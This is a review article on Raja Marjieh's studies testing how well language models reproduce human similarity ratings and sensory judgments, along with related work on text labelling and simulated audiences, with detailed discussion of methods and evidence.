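# Raja Marjieh on language models as models of human psychology

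## Language models as a cheaper source of similarity ratings, 2022–2023

Raja Marjieh is a cognitive scientist who studies how people and machines represent the world. He is a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which announced his appointment in March 2026 (John, *Announcing 2026 Kempner Institute Research Fellows*, 2026). He came to the subject from physics and did his doctoral work at Princeton University in the laboratory of the psychologist Tom Griffiths.

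Since 2022, Marjieh and various co-authors have tested how closely large language models (LLMs) reproduce human judgments. LLMs are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so models that reproduce them could be a practical substitute. A model that answers as people do might also help psychologists understand how people arrive at their answers.

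Psychologists can use a language model in three ways, and evidence that is good enough for one may be far too weak for another. They can use it as a proxy, a cheaper measurement in place of human judgments, much as climate scientists estimate past temperatures from the width of tree rings. A proxy has to rise and fall with the thing it measures, but it doesn't have to work the same way. They can also use the model as a silicon subject, which takes a participant's place in a study, receives the instructions and gives the answers. Or they can use it as a cognitive model, meant to explain how people produce their behaviour as well as to predict it. The papers of 2022 and early 2023 are almost entirely about proxies for human similarity ratings.

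### The cost of comparing everything with everything

A similarity judgment is a rating of how alike two things are. On a scale from 0 to 6, a tiger and a leopard might get a 5 and a tiger and a tortoise a 1. Psychologists can't observe mental representations directly, but they can infer some of their structure from the pattern of these ratings. The ratings for every pair in a set form a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each item. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which the psychologist Roger Shepard developed, turns that table into a map by moving points until similar items are close together and dissimilar ones are far apart. People can often interpret the resulting layout, which might have big cats in one corner and reptiles in another.

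Rating every pair takes much more work as the set grows. A set of N items contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the set roughly quadruples the work. A set of 120 images has 7,140 pairs. In *Words Are All You Need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) put the figure at about 1.25 billion for 50,000 images, which is still a small collection by machine learning standards. People also disagree and lose concentration, so researchers average several ratings per pair. The group proposed having people describe each item separately and letting a machine compare the descriptions. The table compares five ratings per pair with 15 descriptions per item, the numbers the group used in its own experiments.

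| Items | Pairs | Ratings, at five per pair | Descriptions, at 15 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7,140 | 35,700 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 2.5 million | 15,000 |
| 50,000 | about 1.25 billion | about 6.2 billion | 750,000 |

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of descriptions, because writing a sentence takes longer than clicking on a scale. Marjieh and colleagues measured a median total of 187 seconds for the ten or so captions that each sound recording received, and 291 seconds for each video. At that rate, captioning a thousand recordings would take about 52 hours, while 2.5 million ratings would take nearly 3,500 hours even at five seconds each. With 20 recordings, the two methods would take about the same time, so descriptions save time mainly for large sets. Rating every pair is also only one of the classical methods. Some designs choose comparisons adaptively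 and need only on the order of N log N judgments for N items, while others need on the order of N³, even more than rating every pair.

A computer can compare two descriptions once a model has converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, text or image. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the total by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

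Researchers then compare the predicted similarities with the human ones using Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of variance explained, so r = 0.8 means 64% and r = 0.5 only 25%. No model should be expected to reach 1, since the human averages contain noise. Inter-rater reliability gives a rough ceiling. To estimate it, researchers split the participants in half, check how well one half's average ratings predict the other's, and then adjust the result upwards because each half has fewer raters than the whole group.

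### Descriptions of 720 images

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, tested the idea on six sets of photographs that people had already rated for similarity. The sets covered animals, fruits, vegetables, automobiles, furniture and assorted objects, with 120 images in each. Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Griffiths had published the ratings in 2018. They had also tried to predict them using the internal representations of a convolutional neural network, a type of model that classifies pictures, and this network was the baseline for the 2022 paper.

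The new study recruited 328 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They described images one at a time in at least five words, leaving out unimportant details and not starting with "There is". Each image received 15 descriptions on average. The researchers ran the descriptions through BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words in sentences, and averaged the resulting embeddings to get one per image.

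A second method used a short label for each image, such as "red onion", instead of sentences. The researchers gave these labels to ConceptNet Numberbatch, a word-embedding model that draws on a graph of commonsense relations between concepts. The labels came with the datasets, except for the animals, which the researchers labelled by hand.

Unmodified embeddings predicted human ratings poorly. BERT embeddings explained 23% of the variance, while a much cruder method, which counts two images as alike if they have the same label and as different otherwise, explained 31%.

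A step borrowed from Peterson's team made the approach work. Instead of just adding up the products of the two lists, the researchers gave each position k its own weight, so that similarity became the sum of w<sub>k</sub> · x<sub>k</sub> · y<sub>k</sub>. They fitted the weights to human ratings with ridge regression, which keeps weights small to limit the fitting of noise. An embedding contains much information that has no bearing on how alike two chairs look to people, and the weights can reduce its influence. Because a model with 768 adjustable weights, as for BERT, could easily fit noise, the researchers held out a sixth of the images at a time and tested the predictions on those.

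| Source of the embedding | Variance explained, no weights | With weights, images used in fitting | With weights, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, from descriptions | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Numberbatch, from labels | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| BERT and Numberbatch together | – | – | 0.66 |
| Peterson's image network | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

On held-out images, the combination of BERT and Numberbatch clearly outperformed the image network, scoring 0.66 against 0.49. The combination's scores varied widely between image sets, with 0.85 for automobiles and 0.44 for fruits. The image network did equally well on animals but poorly on furniture, where it scored 0.35 against the combination's 0.64.

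Despite the paper's title, the large language model contributed the smaller part of this success. BERT by itself did slightly worse than the image network, and adding it to Numberbatch gained three percentage points. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 descriptions blurs together different aspects of an image, whereas a label expresses one aspect clearly. The good scores also depend on weights fitted to human ratings of five sixths of the 120 images, which is 100 images, or 4,950 rated pairs. A researcher who had only descriptions of a new kind of material would have been back at the unweighted scores of 0.23 or 0.35.

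In the discussion section, Marjieh and his coauthors conclude that human similarity judgments are grounded in semantic understanding and language. The data do not require this conclusion, because descriptions could also predict ratings if both came from the same perception. Someone who sees a tiger and a leopard can notice the feline shape, write "big cat" in one task and give a high rating in the other, without using language to judge the similarity. Marjieh and his coauthors do acknowledge that how things look can differ from how people talk about them. Based on the cases where the image network and Numberbatch disagreed most, they hypothesize that people go by appearance when objects are unfamiliar and ignore it when they know what they are looking at. They also hypothesize that descriptions of chords might miss more of what novices hear than of what trained musicians hear, because novices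 mostly lack words for chords.

Other researchers have since compared the two kinds of similarity. *Representations in vision and language converge* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 people judged the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of 100 sentences describing those scenes. The two kinds of similarity converged, at least for everyday scenes, which are very easy to put into words.

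### 611 networks, and sounds and videos

A comparison with only one image network is weak evidence that text predicts similarity ratings better than images do, because a better image model might have won. *Words Are All You Need?*, which Marjieh presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in May 2023, addressed that objection by testing 611 pretrained models that use no text (569 for images, 36 for audio and 6 for video). The group compared each model's internal representations with human ratings.

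For images, they kept three of the old sets: animals, furniture and vegetables. They added 100 recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in various emotional tones, and 100 short clips of human activities. For all 4,950 pairs in each of these new sets, participants rated how similar the speakers' emotions or the activities were. In total, 1,492 people in the United States took part, including those who wrote captions and tags.

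Besides captions, the group collected tags, which are single words or very short phrases, using a procedure it designed called STEP-Tag. The first person to see an item typed at least one tag. Each person after that rated the existing tags from one to five stars or flagged them as irrelevant, and could add tags they thought were missing. Most chains had at least ten people. A tag disappeared once more than two people had flagged it. Participants earned one cent each time another participant kept one of their tags, and were removed from the experiment if others flagged two or more of their tags.

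For the videos, similarities computed from the finished tags correlated with human ratings at r = 0.74, compared with 0.44 for tags from the first person in each chain and 0.35 for a single well-rated tag per video. The activity labels that came with the video dataset reached 0.64. Marjieh and colleagues call this check small and exploratory, but the differences are large, and they fit the idea that people weigh several aspects of a scene when they compare it with another.

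The methods ranked in the same order for images, sounds and videos. Networks that work from pixels or sound waves did worst. The best family of image models averaged r = 0.66, the best audio model reached 0.51 and the best video model reached 0.65. Text-based methods did better on average. "Stacked" representations, which concatenate the embedding from the best text model with those from the five best perceptual networks, did best. No method reached the inter-rater reliability of the human participants, though the stacked representations came close.

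Stacking helps, so descriptions must leave out something that pictures and sounds retain, and the reverse. It helps only a little, so the overlap must be considerable. Surprisingly, stacked representations from CLIP did no better than those from separately trained models, even though CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from images and their captions together. The group guesses that learning one joint space loses information from both sources. A small drawback of stacking is that it relies on human ratings, both to choose the five "best" networks and, using pairs among 20 items, to set how heavily the text counts. Someone with no ratings would have to trust the published ranking.

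Among the image models in the survey, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a photograph, was only weakly related to agreement with people (r = 0.26). The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network, was a somewhat better predictor (r = 0.39). Some models, such as the image transformer BEiT, scored high on ImageNet but arranged the images quite differently from the way people do.

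In this second paper the group left the fitted weights out of the main results because they had found them unstable. The weights often helped with captions but could make other embeddings worse. Most of the text-based scores therefore involved no training on human ratings, which removes the main weakness of the earlier study. The group also benefited from a newer language model, which its makers had trained further to place sentences with related meanings close together.

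### The comparison and the description

Participants in these studies still saw the tiger or heard the angry voice and decided what to mention. The language model then compared the items with one another. Having people make these comparisons becomes expensive for large sets because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

In one experiment in the supplement to *Words Are All You Need?*, the researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to rate similarity directly instead of using embeddings. Each prompt contained three examples, each with two lists of human tags and the similarity rating people had given the images, followed by a new pair for GPT-3 to rate. The researchers did this four times with different examples and averaged the answers. The correlation with human ratings was 0.62 across the image sets, close to that of the best image models,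 although the prompts used human ratings for only 12 pairs. The researchers thought this surprisingly good. Within a year they were asking GPT models about colours, sounds and tastes.

In the other experiment, they replaced the human describers with three publicly available image-captioning models, and the best of the language models compared the captions as before. The correlation fell to 0.29, or about 8% of the variance, so automating the descriptions worked much less well than automating the comparisons. This result reflects the limits of 2022 captioning models more than those of machine description in general.

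*Cheaper Spaces* (2025) proposes a cheaper method that uses existing semantic vector spaces and needs no new descriptions, judgments or training. It reports that some of these spaces approximate human similarity ratings quickly and at low cost, but a researcher still needs a few human ratings to find out which ones do.

The two papers give fairly strong evidence that language models can serve as a proxy for human similarity ratings, because they cover several kinds of material, compare many methods, and include a human ceiling for comparison. They give only weak evidence that the models compare things the way people do, as one of their own results shows. The group also tested classical text-processing methods that use no neural network and do little more than count the words two descriptions share, giving rare words more weight. These methods predicted the ratings well enough that the group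 recommends them wherever no suitable model exists, for instance in languages with little digital text. Word counting is not a plausible theory of how people see a likeness between two animals, so much of its success must come from the words people chose for the descriptions.

A later paper, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), gives another reason for caution, because a model can give roughly the right answers one at a time and still organise the material differently from people. The paper compares models with people on their ratings of sentences and on the pattern of similarities among those ratings. GPT-4 matched the human ratings best and most consistently. Models and people agreed substantially less on the similarity patterns, and less than people agreed with one another.

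Marjieh and colleagues give two warnings about their method. Similarities derived from human descriptions carry human biases, so a system trained on them could amplify racial and gender disparities. All the text was also in English and came from participants in the United States. This may matter little when comparing a tiger with a leopard, but it could matter a good deal for the emotion in a voice, because languages divide up emotions differently and a proxy based on American descriptions estimates what Americans would say. The group hoped that STEP-Tag, which needs no pretrained model, would let others collect tags in more languages, and was already extending the work to some of them.

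## Asking language models for sensory judgments, 2023–2024

The caption studies still relied on people to describe each item, but the next project did not. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) presented a first version, which used only GPT-3, as *What Language Reveals about Perception* at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. In the full study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar two colours, tones or tastes are. The models received only a written specification of each one, such as a frequency in hertz.

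Philosophers have long asked how much a person could learn about colour or sound from words alone. Marjieh and colleagues imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text, and ask how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world the visitors could reconstruct. A language model is in roughly the visitors' position, with an unusually helpful archive that includes music theory, colour charts and the published results of psychology experiments.

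### The prompt and the scores

Each prompt began with one sentence about the dataset and one about the rating scale. As in the earlier GPT-3 experiment with tags, three examples with human ratings came next, and then the target pair. The examples made the models answer with numbers. The researchers chose them at random and used the same three for every pair in a dataset, so that the prompts contained few of the human ratings the models had to predict. In the smallest dataset, though, three examples are about a tenth of the 28 pairs.

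The researchers collected ten ratings per pair from each model and averaged them to fill in a similarity matrix. They then correlated this matrix with the human one, using only the entries on one side of the diagonal because the other side repeats the same pairs.

For loudness and taste, the human data were counts of how often people mistook one stimulus for another. The researchers converted these into similarities with the formula s<sub>xy</sub> = √(p<sub>xy</sub> · p<sub>yx</sub> / (p<sub>xx</sub> · p<sub>yy</sub>)), where p<sub>xy</sub> is the probability of taking x for y. The similarity is 0 for two tastes that people never confuse and 1 for two that they confuse as often as they recognise them.

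| Modality | Stimuli | Human data | Best model | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | newly collected | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 85% |
| Loudness | 8 tones | published 1978 | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 79% |
| Colours | 14 colours | published 1954 | GPT-4 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | newly collected | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Taste | 10 flavours | published 1999 | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 29% |
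| Timbre | 12 instruments | compiled 2018 | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 18% |

The three high scores are all for stimuli that have a natural numerical description, whereas an oboe or the taste of quinine has little more than a name. The loudness score is probably the least impressive, since subtracting one decibel value from another would already predict the judgments fairly well for eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels. The published confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty. The researchers computed the interval for pitch, 0.91 to 0.92, by resampling the model's answers, so it leaves out the uncertainty from testing only these people and these tones.

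The matrices contain more than a general tendency for nearby things to be similar. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart, where one frequency is double the other, as especially alike, and the models' ratings rose sharply at that distance. Multidimensional scaling turned the pitch ratings into a spiral that completes one turn per octave, a shape psychologists already knew from human data. The researchers had first averaged the ratings over all pairs the same distance apart, which helps make the spiral regular but can't have created the octave peak. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel, and its consonant ratings grouped sounds by where in the mouth a speaker makes them.

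### Matching the average of a group

For pitch and consonants, the researchers could compare the models with the inter-rater reliability of their participants. For pitch, reliability was 0.95 and GPT-4 scored 0.92. For consonants, the figures were 0.63 and 0.57. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs on a par with humans.

"Human performance" here means a group's performance. The researchers took the correlation r between the two halves of the participants and adjusted it upward with the usual Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). A reliability of 0.63 corresponds to a correlation of 0.46 between the halves. GPT-4 predicts the average consonant rating nearly as well as a second group of 64 people would.

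A good model could do better than that second group, because the group's average would also contain noise. A noise-free prediction could reach the square root of the reliability, which is 0.79 for consonants and 0.97 for pitch. GPT-4 is close to this limit for pitch and well below it for consonants.

Matching the average rating is also very different from matching one person's ratings. The 64 participants each rated about 55 pairs of consonants, which gives roughly 14 to 30 ratings per pair, depending on whether the order of the two sounds counts. Working backwards from 0.63 with the general form of the same formula implies that two people's ratings would correlate at only about 0.1 or less. A model that imitated a typical participant would therefore score far lower than GPT-4 did.

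A model that gives ratings near the human average will look more typical than any real participant, because the average is closer to most people's ratings than those ratings are to each other. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, where they had models rate thousands of words. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about how positive or negative a word is more closely than those people agreed with one another. Marjieh and colleagues studied only averages and left differences between individuals to later work.

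### Remembered ratings and remembered theory

Training-data contamination is a concern because the models may have seen published ratings in their training text. Four of the six datasets had already been published, including the colour ratings, which date from 1954. The pitch and consonant ratings were new, so the models could not have memorised them. Memorisation also explains the scores poorly, because the highest score is for new data and the two lowest are for published data.

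The 25 tones in the pitch data were standard musical notes, and tables matching notes to frequencies are common on the web. A model could therefore have identified "261.63 Hz" as middle C and based its answer on the note name. To test this, Marjieh and colleagues shifted each frequency up or down by 0.1 semitone, or about 0.6%, which turns middle C into roughly 263.1 or 260.1 Hz. If the models depended on exact table entries, their scores should have dropped sharply. GPT-3 still reached 0.86 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.89, while GPT-4 rose to 0.95. The researchers suggest that the exact values had produced octave peaks somewhat exaggerated relative to those in the human data.

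This control shows that the model's judgments don't depend on an exact match. The model could still round each frequency to the nearest note, since 263.1 Hz is much closer to middle C than to any other note, or calculate that one frequency is about twice the other.

Collecting new ratings also can't rule out that a model has learned the theory behind them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it correctly mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. For consonants, 78% of its explanations contained the word "articulation", as a phonetics textbook's would. These explanations may not describe how GPT-4 produced the ratings, but they show that the relevant theory was available to it. This hardly matters if the model is used as a proxy for human judgments, as long as the theory gives the right answer, but it matters a lot if the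 model is meant to explain human cognition, because participants who have never studied phonetics must be making their judgments another way.

### The lower-bound argument

The paper's main theoretical claim concerns grounding, the connection of words to perception and action in the world. The models learn statistical regularities in text. People also see, hear, act and talk with one another, so their experience of language is much richer. If a model trained on text can still reproduce human ratings, the text must have contained the information it needed. Marjieh and colleagues call the result a "lower bound" on the perceptual information in language, because language may carry more than the model extracted.

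The high score for pitch shows that text contains a lot of information about pitch, but the 0.42 for timbre doesn't show that text contains little about timbre, because a better model might find more. GPT-4's results are also weaker evidence about text, since OpenAI trained it on images as well. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 provide better evidence, and both scored above 0.6 for pitch, loudness and colours. The three human ratings in each prompt also gave the models a little information that didn't come from their training data.

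Later work partly addresses that leak. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) used the same colour, pitch and taste data but gave the models no example ratings. Singh and Chopra entered short descriptions into four small open models and compared the activations in each layer. An arrangement like the human one appeared in the middle layers and mostly weakened towards the output. For colour, it was a recognisable wheel. Taste was again the weakest match, because the overall layout was right but agreement on individual pairs was poor. Singh and Chopra warn against treating a similar geometry as evidence of human-like perception.

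Colour allowed the most direct test of what information GPT-4 was using, because the researchers could present the same 14 colours in several ways. When the colours were given as hex codes, the six-digit codes used on web pages, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.79 with colour names such as "azure" or "lawn green", even though two of the 14 colours were both called "red", and 0.77 with pictures showing each pair of colours side by side. For the last version, 17 people in the United Kingdom supplied word associations through STEP-Tag. GPT-4 compared those lists without being told the colours, and the correlation was 0.53.

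The results with colour names show that GPT-4 doesn't need to do arithmetic on exact colour codes, though it could still have recalled an approximate code for "azure". The results with associations show that even indirect talk about colours carries some information about their similarity. The picture score comes from a harder version of the task, with no examples and a single rating per pair, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 does better with text than with images. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4 can judge colour similarity about as well from text as from images.

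However, a high correlation can mean less than it seems. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) repeated the colour test with 93 colours and added a baseline that the earlier work had lacked, which was distance in LAB, a standard system of colour coordinates. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.77 with those of people with typical colour vision, while LAB distance, which requires no language model, correlated at 0.71.

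They then used a stricter test, which takes two similarity matrices without colour labels and tries to match the items using only the pattern of distances. It paired 91.4% of GPT-4's colours with the right human ones, compared with 11.8% for GPT-3.5 and 4.3% for the simple LAB formula. Guessing would give about 1%. Between people with red–green colour blindness and typical viewers, the method matched only 7.5% of the colours. GPT-4's colour ratings therefore have a detailed human structure that the LAB formula lacks, and the correlation alone would not have shown most of this difference.

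### Did pictures help, and what about the body?

GPT-4 improved on the average of the other models by about as much for colours (0.15) as for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). If perception needs grounding, its training on images should have helped most with colour. Marjieh and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions were not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. Six were about the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five were about action with a part of the body, such as the hand or torso. Because the models kept answering that they had no body, the researchers changed the question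 to how much "human beings" experience each thing.

Models agreed with people most on the non-sensory dimensions and least on the bodily ones. The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. Three of the four models did so on every sense and every body part. GPT-4 showed no sign of it on any of the seven non-sensory dimensions, on four of the six senses, or on two of the five body parts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the bodily results were weaker because people may rarely write about how they move, or because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

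This mostly doesn't conflict with the six-modality study, because rating how much the torso is involved in "flower" is a different task from comparing 440 Hz with 880 Hz. Marjieh's group tested whether text preserves the layout of a single sensory scale, not the many ways in which an ordinary thing involves the senses and the body, and they tested nothing to do with movement. A model can do well on the first task and badly on the second. The low scores for taste and timbre had already suggested that the six-modality result was uneven.

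The disagreement about vision is more substantial. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on dimensions that correlate with vision in human ratings. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement, but only 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. Neither study can isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from its predecessor in many other ways and OpenAI has not published the details. Xu's comparison is still better evidence that images help with some judgments, even if not with colour codes, because it covers far more dimensions. The other study has a single visual task, on which the text-only models were already doing well.

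Tests with blind people make it less surprising that language models can learn so much about perception from text. *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* describes an experiment in which sighted adults, adults blind from birth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether someone could see or hear a thing in a described situation, for instance at a glance from across the street. Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs, though the models underestimated what people can perceive. The results show that a person can make these judgments without sight, but blind people still have hearing, touch and a lifetime of conversation, so their answers don't show that a system with no senses can do the same.

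### Naming colours in English and Russian

The study's second experiment tested whether the language of the prompt changes the answer. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), while English speakers usually call both "blue". The researchers showed 330 standard colour samples to 103 native English speakers in the United Kingdom and 51 native Russian speakers, who chose the best of 15 names for each sample. The models received hex codes and the same kind of list in English or Russian.

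To compare two sets of names, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the sets agree on whether two samples share a name, across all pairs of samples. The index is corrected for chance, so random naming scores about 0 and identical grouping scores 1.

| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Earlier laboratory study with people | 0.73–0.75 | – |

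GPT-4's color naming came closest to people's, but the match remained clearly below the agreement between two separate groups of people. Most oddly, it made turquoise the main name for 46 samples, while people did so for 15. It reproduced the Russian distinction between *siniy* and *goluboy*, using them for 18 and 33 samples respectively, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. It also separated violet from lilac much as they did.

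Marjieh and colleagues suggest that language might change the perceptual representation itself, or that each language might attach its own names to the same representation. Naming data alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, and similarity ratings collected in both languages would be a better test. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the size of the language component also affects colour vocabulary in models that take real images as input, even when the visual component stays the same.

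In one control, the researchers replaced hex codes with LAB or another scientific coordinate system. GPT-4's similarity ratings held up, but its colour naming got worse, which the researchers attribute to the many hex values in web page code. This seriously limits any claim that the model has a general representation of colour, since a person can name a colour patch by looking at it, without needing the right notation.

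The paper lists further limits. It treats a colour as one wavelength and a tone as one frequency, which is an idealisation. It covers only two languages, and the result may not extend to those with little text online. Models also inherit biases from their training data. The group therefore advises that researchers using models "should always benchmark them against genuine human data". The scores support this advice. A researcher could not have predicted from the prompt that pitch would reach 0.92 and timbre only 0.42, so anyone working with a new kind of stimulus needs at least some human ratings to find out how closely the model matches people.

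### From descriptions to real pictures and sounds

Later studies have increasingly given models the stimulus itself. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate all 64,620 pairs in a set of 360 rock photographs. They turned the ratings into eight-dimensional maps and compared these with a map from human ratings. GPT-4o's map matched the human one very well on lightness (0.93) and shininess (0.91) but poorly on red–green hue (0.32), although the hue information reappeared when they allowed ten dimensions.

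Sanders and colleagues also used each map to predict how a different group of people had learned to sort rocks into categories. GPT-4o's map explained about 89% of the variance and the human map 83.5%. The human map was noisy because most pairs had received only one or two human ratings, so its lower score doesn't show that the model captures human perception better than people do. With five extra human-rated features added, the figures were 92.8% and 92.1%. Sanders and colleagues describe the model as a proxy and say that matching geometry doesn't explain how people see. It served the purpose Marjieh's group had hoped for in 2022, standing in for human ratings when there are too many pairs for people to rate.

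Ratings of a fixed set of stimuli can miss preferences that a model would show for other stimuli. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) adapts a method that psychologists, including Marjieh, use with people. A model repeatedly chooses which of two generated images better fits a word such as "trustworthy", and each choice shapes the next image. Tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models found familiar biases and some that direct questions had not revealed.

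Sound has proved harder for models than pictures. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether speech models share the human tendency to hear some words as rounded and others as pointed. The best of eight models correlated with human ratings at 0.47, against a human ceiling of 0.84, and three showed no significant correlation. Results for smell, which the six-modality study left out, also look uneven. According to *AromaGen* (2026), the relations between smells that GPT-4o recovers from text correlate with human judgments, but a language model inferring real scents from people's descriptions did much better on some than on others.

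In November 2026, Abbood, Fu and Collier, in *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, played well-known tunes such as "Happy Birthday" to 21 models that accept audio. Most named only one tune in eight correctly, the rate expected from guessing. Seven did well enough for the main experiment once the prompt included labelled recordings of the candidate tunes. The researchers then varied the speed of the tunes. People typically recognise a melody when each note lasts between about 0.16 and 1.28 seconds, and most of the seven models at first did best in a similar range. When the researchers changed the speed of the labelled recordings, the range in which the models did best shifted accordingly.

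## Where models matched people and where they differed, 2023–2025

In the studies of colours and tones, the models mainly rated pairs. Marjieh has also co-authored papers in which models label texts, act as an audience or replace people in a chain. How well the models matched people depended heavily on the task, and sometimes on how the researchers asked the question.

### Labelling texts

Psychologists who study emotion on social media may need labels for tens of thousands of posts. A common shortcut is to count words from a fixed dictionary of, say, angry or joyful terms, but this mostly ignores context. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo instead. They took about 47,900 human-labelled tweets, headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages and asked the models short questions,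 such as whether a text was positive, neutral or negative.

The dictionaries did much worse than the models on 213 news headlines that eight people had rated from 1 to 7. GPT-4's ratings of sentiment and four emotions correlated with the human averages at 0.66 to 0.75, compared with 0.22 to 0.30 for the dictionary scores. The human ratings were available only on request, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

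For category labels, the researchers used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either precision (P) or recall (R) is low. For a label such as "angry", precision is the share of the model's "angry" labels that people agree with, and recall is the share of the texts people labeled angry that the model also labeled angry. On Reddit comments about morality, GPT-4 matched the human labels about 90% of the time or more for each of six moral concerns, but its F1 for purity was only 0.19. Few comments expressed any one concern, so a model could get high accuracy by nearly always answering no.

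Even with the best GPT version chosen for each dataset, GPT averaged 0.665 across 14 other datasets, compared with 0.735 for the best specialised models. For the eight African languages, the average rose from 0.455 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.600 with GPT-4 Turbo. Some of that improvement could be due to contamination, since the African tweets came out in 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to December of that year. Newer versions weren't always better. F1 for the sentiment of English tweets fell from 0.685 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.615 with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 had labelled more of the neutral tweets as positive or negative, and GPT-4 Turbo did so to a lesser extent.

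In this study, the model takes the place of a human reader. The prompt for emotions in tweets asked about the writer's state of mind, but the scores measure agreement with human readers. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown GPT can detect what a person feels. Agreement with readers is usually enough for a researcher who would otherwise have hired annotators.

### Playing the listener

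A simulated listener is a silicon subject because the model has to react as a particular kind of person would, which is harder than annotating. In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a system to help people choose their words, such as a barista hoping for a bigger tip or an airline representative after a crash. GPT-4 first suggests four pieces of advice, one of them deliberately unorthodox. It then drafts three messages for each of the ten ways to use one or two pieces of advice, which makes 30 drafts. Finally, it simulates the intended audience and compares the drafts two at a time. The system recommends the draft that wins the most comparisons.

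In the version that Liu, Yen and colleagues presented in 2025, 652 people in the United Kingdom rated messages for eight scenarios from 0 to 10, with 20 ratings per message. The recommended messages averaged 6.42, against 5.60 for messages GPT-4 wrote straight away and 5.88 for those it wrote after reasoning about the situation. Liu, Yen and colleagues write that the recommended messages scored higher than those written straight away in all eight scenarios, but in the published scores they are slightly behind in two, the barista and a young man on a dating app.

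These averages are weak evidence about GPT-4 as a listener, because a system that writes 30 drafts from varied advice may simply write better ones. A more direct test is how often GPT-4 and the human raters favoured the same draft in a pair, where chance would give 50%. Agreement averaged 59% across the eight scenarios. It was 78% for sharing secrets with a coworker, 63% to 67% in four other scenarios, 53% for haggling, 43% for a white lie about a date's outfit and 41% for the dating app.

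With only 30 drafts, a ranking unrelated to the human one would typically land about six points above or below 50% agreement. The two lowest figures are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 ranked drafts in the opposite order to people, and no evidence that it could predict their preferences. The published significance tests overstate the certainty of all the results because they treat the 435 pairs as independent, although each draft appears in 29 of them. For haggling, agreement rose to 69% once the researchers left out the unorthodox advice, but they found this out by looking at the human ratings, which someone using the system in place of people wouldn't have.

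Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict which of two Reddit comments had received at least three times as many upvotes as the other. Its accuracy across five forums averaged 72% when it played an ordinary Reddit user and 71% when it reasoned without a role. Playing a user who enjoys funny comments raised its accuracy on a cooking forum from 60% to 70.5% and lowered it on a social science forum from 79% to 62%. The description of the audience affected accuracy much more than the role-playing did, and only data from real users could show which description was right.

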